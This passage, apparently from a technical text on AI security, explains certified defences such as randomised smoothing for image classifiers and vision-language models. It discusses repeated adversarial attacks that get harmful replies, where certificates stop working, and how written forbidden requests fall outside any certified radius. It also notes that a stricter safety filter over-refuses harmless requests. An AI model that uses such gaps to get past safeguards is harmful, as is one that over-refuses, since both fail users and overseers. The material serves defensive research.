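Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and later attempts tend to be better. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, an automated search that used such feedback succeeded 69% of the time, and the human competitors collectively succeeded in every case. Someone who finds a working picture can also share it with others, who then need only one attempt.

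Other kinds of dependence help the defender. Suppose the 1% average arises because one harmful request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Real results lie between this extreme and full independence. If the attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical-interface tests had been independent, at least one of the 200 in each scenario would almost certainly have succeeded, yet all 200 failed in about a fifth of the scenarios. An operator can also suspend an account that keeps triggering a filter, although this works less well against attackers with many accounts.

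The formula therefore shows that small percentages can be misleading, but it does not predict how well a defence will withstand repeated attacks. Researchers have to measure that with an attacker who makes many attempts and learns from them.

### Guarantees from random noise

Testing can't rule out undiscovered attacks, so some researchers have tried to prove that their defences work. A certified defence guarantees mathematically that no perturbation below a stated size can change the model's output for a given image.

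The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee it can give with bell-curve noise. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
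3. Return the most common label.
4. Use the votes to estimate $p_A$, the probability of the most common label, and $p_B$, the probability of the runner-up. To be safe, use a low estimate for $p_A$ and a high one for $p_B$.

The label then stays the same for every perturbation with a length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Length here means $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28. If $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, then

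$$R=0.125\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.32 .$$

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original picture and one around the perturbed picture. If the perturbation is short compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap so much that the votes can't change much. With two labels, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If 90% of the original cloud lies on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is a distance of 0.32 when $\sigma = 0.25$. A perturbation of that length moves the centre of the cloud onto the boundary and ties the vote, while any shorter one leaves the original label in the majority.

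This argument uses only the vote shares, so it applies to a network of any size or design. It guarantees that the label won't change, but not that the label is right. There is also a small chance, which researchers set, that the random sample gave a misleading estimate of the vote shares.

The noise makes classification harder. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that reaches at least the stated radius.

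| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

### How little the radius covers

A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 has a length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2 ,$$

which is 38 times the radius of 0.32. Changing every value by just one of its 256 levels gives a length of 1.5, which is also outside. Within the radius, an attacker could change only about 104 of the 150,528 values by 8 levels each.

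More noise would extend the radius, but not far enough. Reaching a radius of 12.2 with the same vote shares would require a $\sigma$ of about 9.5. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would hide the image, and the classifier could not keep 90% of the votes.

The guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside the certified radius, though a smoothed model may resist much larger ones in practice. Attackers can still exploit the limits of a guarantee. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack designed to break certified defences.

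### Certifying a vision-language model

Randomised smoothing counts votes for labels, which is difficult to do when a VLM outputs sentences. If two noisy copies of a photograph produce "a dog on grass" and "a dog on a lawn", a simple count treats these as different answers, so there may be no majority.

*CeTAD* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a reply moves from the intended meaning towards a malicious one. It applies randomised smoothing to that distance and also adds noise to the model's internal vectors.

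In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a second model to label each reply harmful or harmless, which reduces the problem to a vote between two labels. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6 with noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study. The average certified radius was similar to those for image classifiers. The method failed to certify one of the four requests they show in detail, because most of the noisy copies produced harmful replies.

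The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100 replies are harmless, a test at 99.9% confidence shows only that the true share of harmless replies is above about 93%, so the radius can't exceed about 0.75. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 1.6. In the experiments, 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. On four data-centre graphics processors, a certificate took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary reply. A busy service would probably be slower, because other users' requests need the same processors.

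The proof allows for mistakes by the judge, but assumes it mislabels harmful and harmless replies equally often. Suppose 60% of the replies are harmful, and the judge misses 30% of these but never flags a harmless reply. It then labels 58% of the replies harmless, so the method could certify the system as safe although most of its replies are harmful. Seferis and colleagues also certify only the label, so the operator still has to decide which reply to show the user.

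Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, avoid judging replies by certifying the image encoder. Their method averages the encoder's vectors over noisy copies of the picture, and it guarantees that this average stays close to the original vector when an attacker changes the picture. Let $S$ be a score for how well the noisy copies agree with the original, from 0 to 1. The cosine similarity stays at 0.5 or above for any perturbation up to a length of

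$$R=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $S=0.95$, the certified radius is about 0.24. The researchers trained two small networks, one to remove noise from the picture and one to correct the encoder's output vector. These raised the average radius for CLIP from 0.118 to 0.267, and the encoder needed no retraining.

The cost to ordinary ability depended on the task and the noise. For CLIP with $\sigma=0.5$, accuracy on pictures from 50 ImageNet classes fell from 95.9% to 86.7%. Choosing the right caption for a picture suffered much more:

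| Noise σ | Correct caption chosen, no smoothing | With smoothing | Certified at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 56.1% | 51.9% | 16.8% |
| 0.25 | 56.1% | 45.2% | 10.8% |
| 0.50 | 56.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% |

More noise made the certified results worse here because many captions are similar, so a small shift in the vector can change which one fits best.

On LLaVA 1.5, smoothing seemed to have almost no effect on accuracy with clean pictures. With $\sigma=0.25$, accuracy stayed at 92% for captioning and 54% for science questions. The caption test used only 100 pictures and counted a caption as correct if it was roughly similar to the original model's. Reading small print would be a harder test. With eight noisy copies, the time per picture rose from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

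Smoothing also helped LLaVA resist large perturbations, raising its accuracy at naming pictures from 3.8% to 87.2% under the strongest attack at 16/255. The certified guarantee doesn't cover this test result, because a perturbation of that size can be about 90 times as long as the average certified radius. At 32/255, accuracy with smoothing was only 35.2%, even though the average similarity between the clean and attacked vectors was 0.51. A similarity of 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

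Xia and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the encoder and both added networks, which is more than many defence papers do. But for LLaVA they used three existing attacks in their original configurations, not new attacks designed to defeat smoothing. In a separate test on CLIP, accuracy fell only from 86.8% against perturbations of length 0.5 to 86.2% at length 16, which is one of the warning signs of a weak attack. The attack did push nearly all the vectors below a similarity of 0.5 at length 16, but it targeted the vectors, not the labels. An attack aimed at the labels might reduce accuracy more.

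Another certificate covers changes to the picture and the text together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an operator cannot simply combine separate guarantees for the picture and the text, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the decision. Its joint guarantee applies to a safety filter and specifies how many text tokens the attacker may change and how much they may alter the picture. The researchers tested it on memes whose picture and words are harmless alone but hateful together. An alternative method, which drops random parts of each input, could not certify any of these memes.

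Their filter can flag a request even if only a minority of its noisy copies look unsafe. For changes to the image alone, with $\sigma=0.25$ and 90% of the copies flagged, lowering the threshold from half the copies to a tenth doubles the certified radius from 0.32 to 0.64. The lower threshold also makes the filter block any harmless request for which more than a tenth of the copies look unsafe. The guarantee prevents small changes from hiding a request that the filter already catches, but it does not limit over-refusal.

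### Why no radius covers written words

Adding words to a picture changes it much more than a faint perturbation does. Turning a single pixel from white to black is a change of length 1.7, which is larger than most of the radii above. Black lettering that covers 2% of a white 224 × 224 image is a change of length about 55.

Better methods might extend the radius, but a guaranteed radius of 55 would make the model useless for reading. Two receipts with different totals can differ by only a few dozen pixels, so a model with that guarantee would have to report the same total for both.

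Some researchers measure change by meaning instead of pixel distance. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* certifies predictions against changes in an object's shape, size or style. This suits changes that should not affect the answer, such as drawing a cat in a different style, but written words often should affect it.

Certified guarantees also have a problem with a forbidden request written on a blank page, because there is no clean original to protect. A certificate for that page would guarantee only that the model treats slightly altered copies the same way, so if the model complies with the request, the certificate would guarantee that it complies with those copies too.
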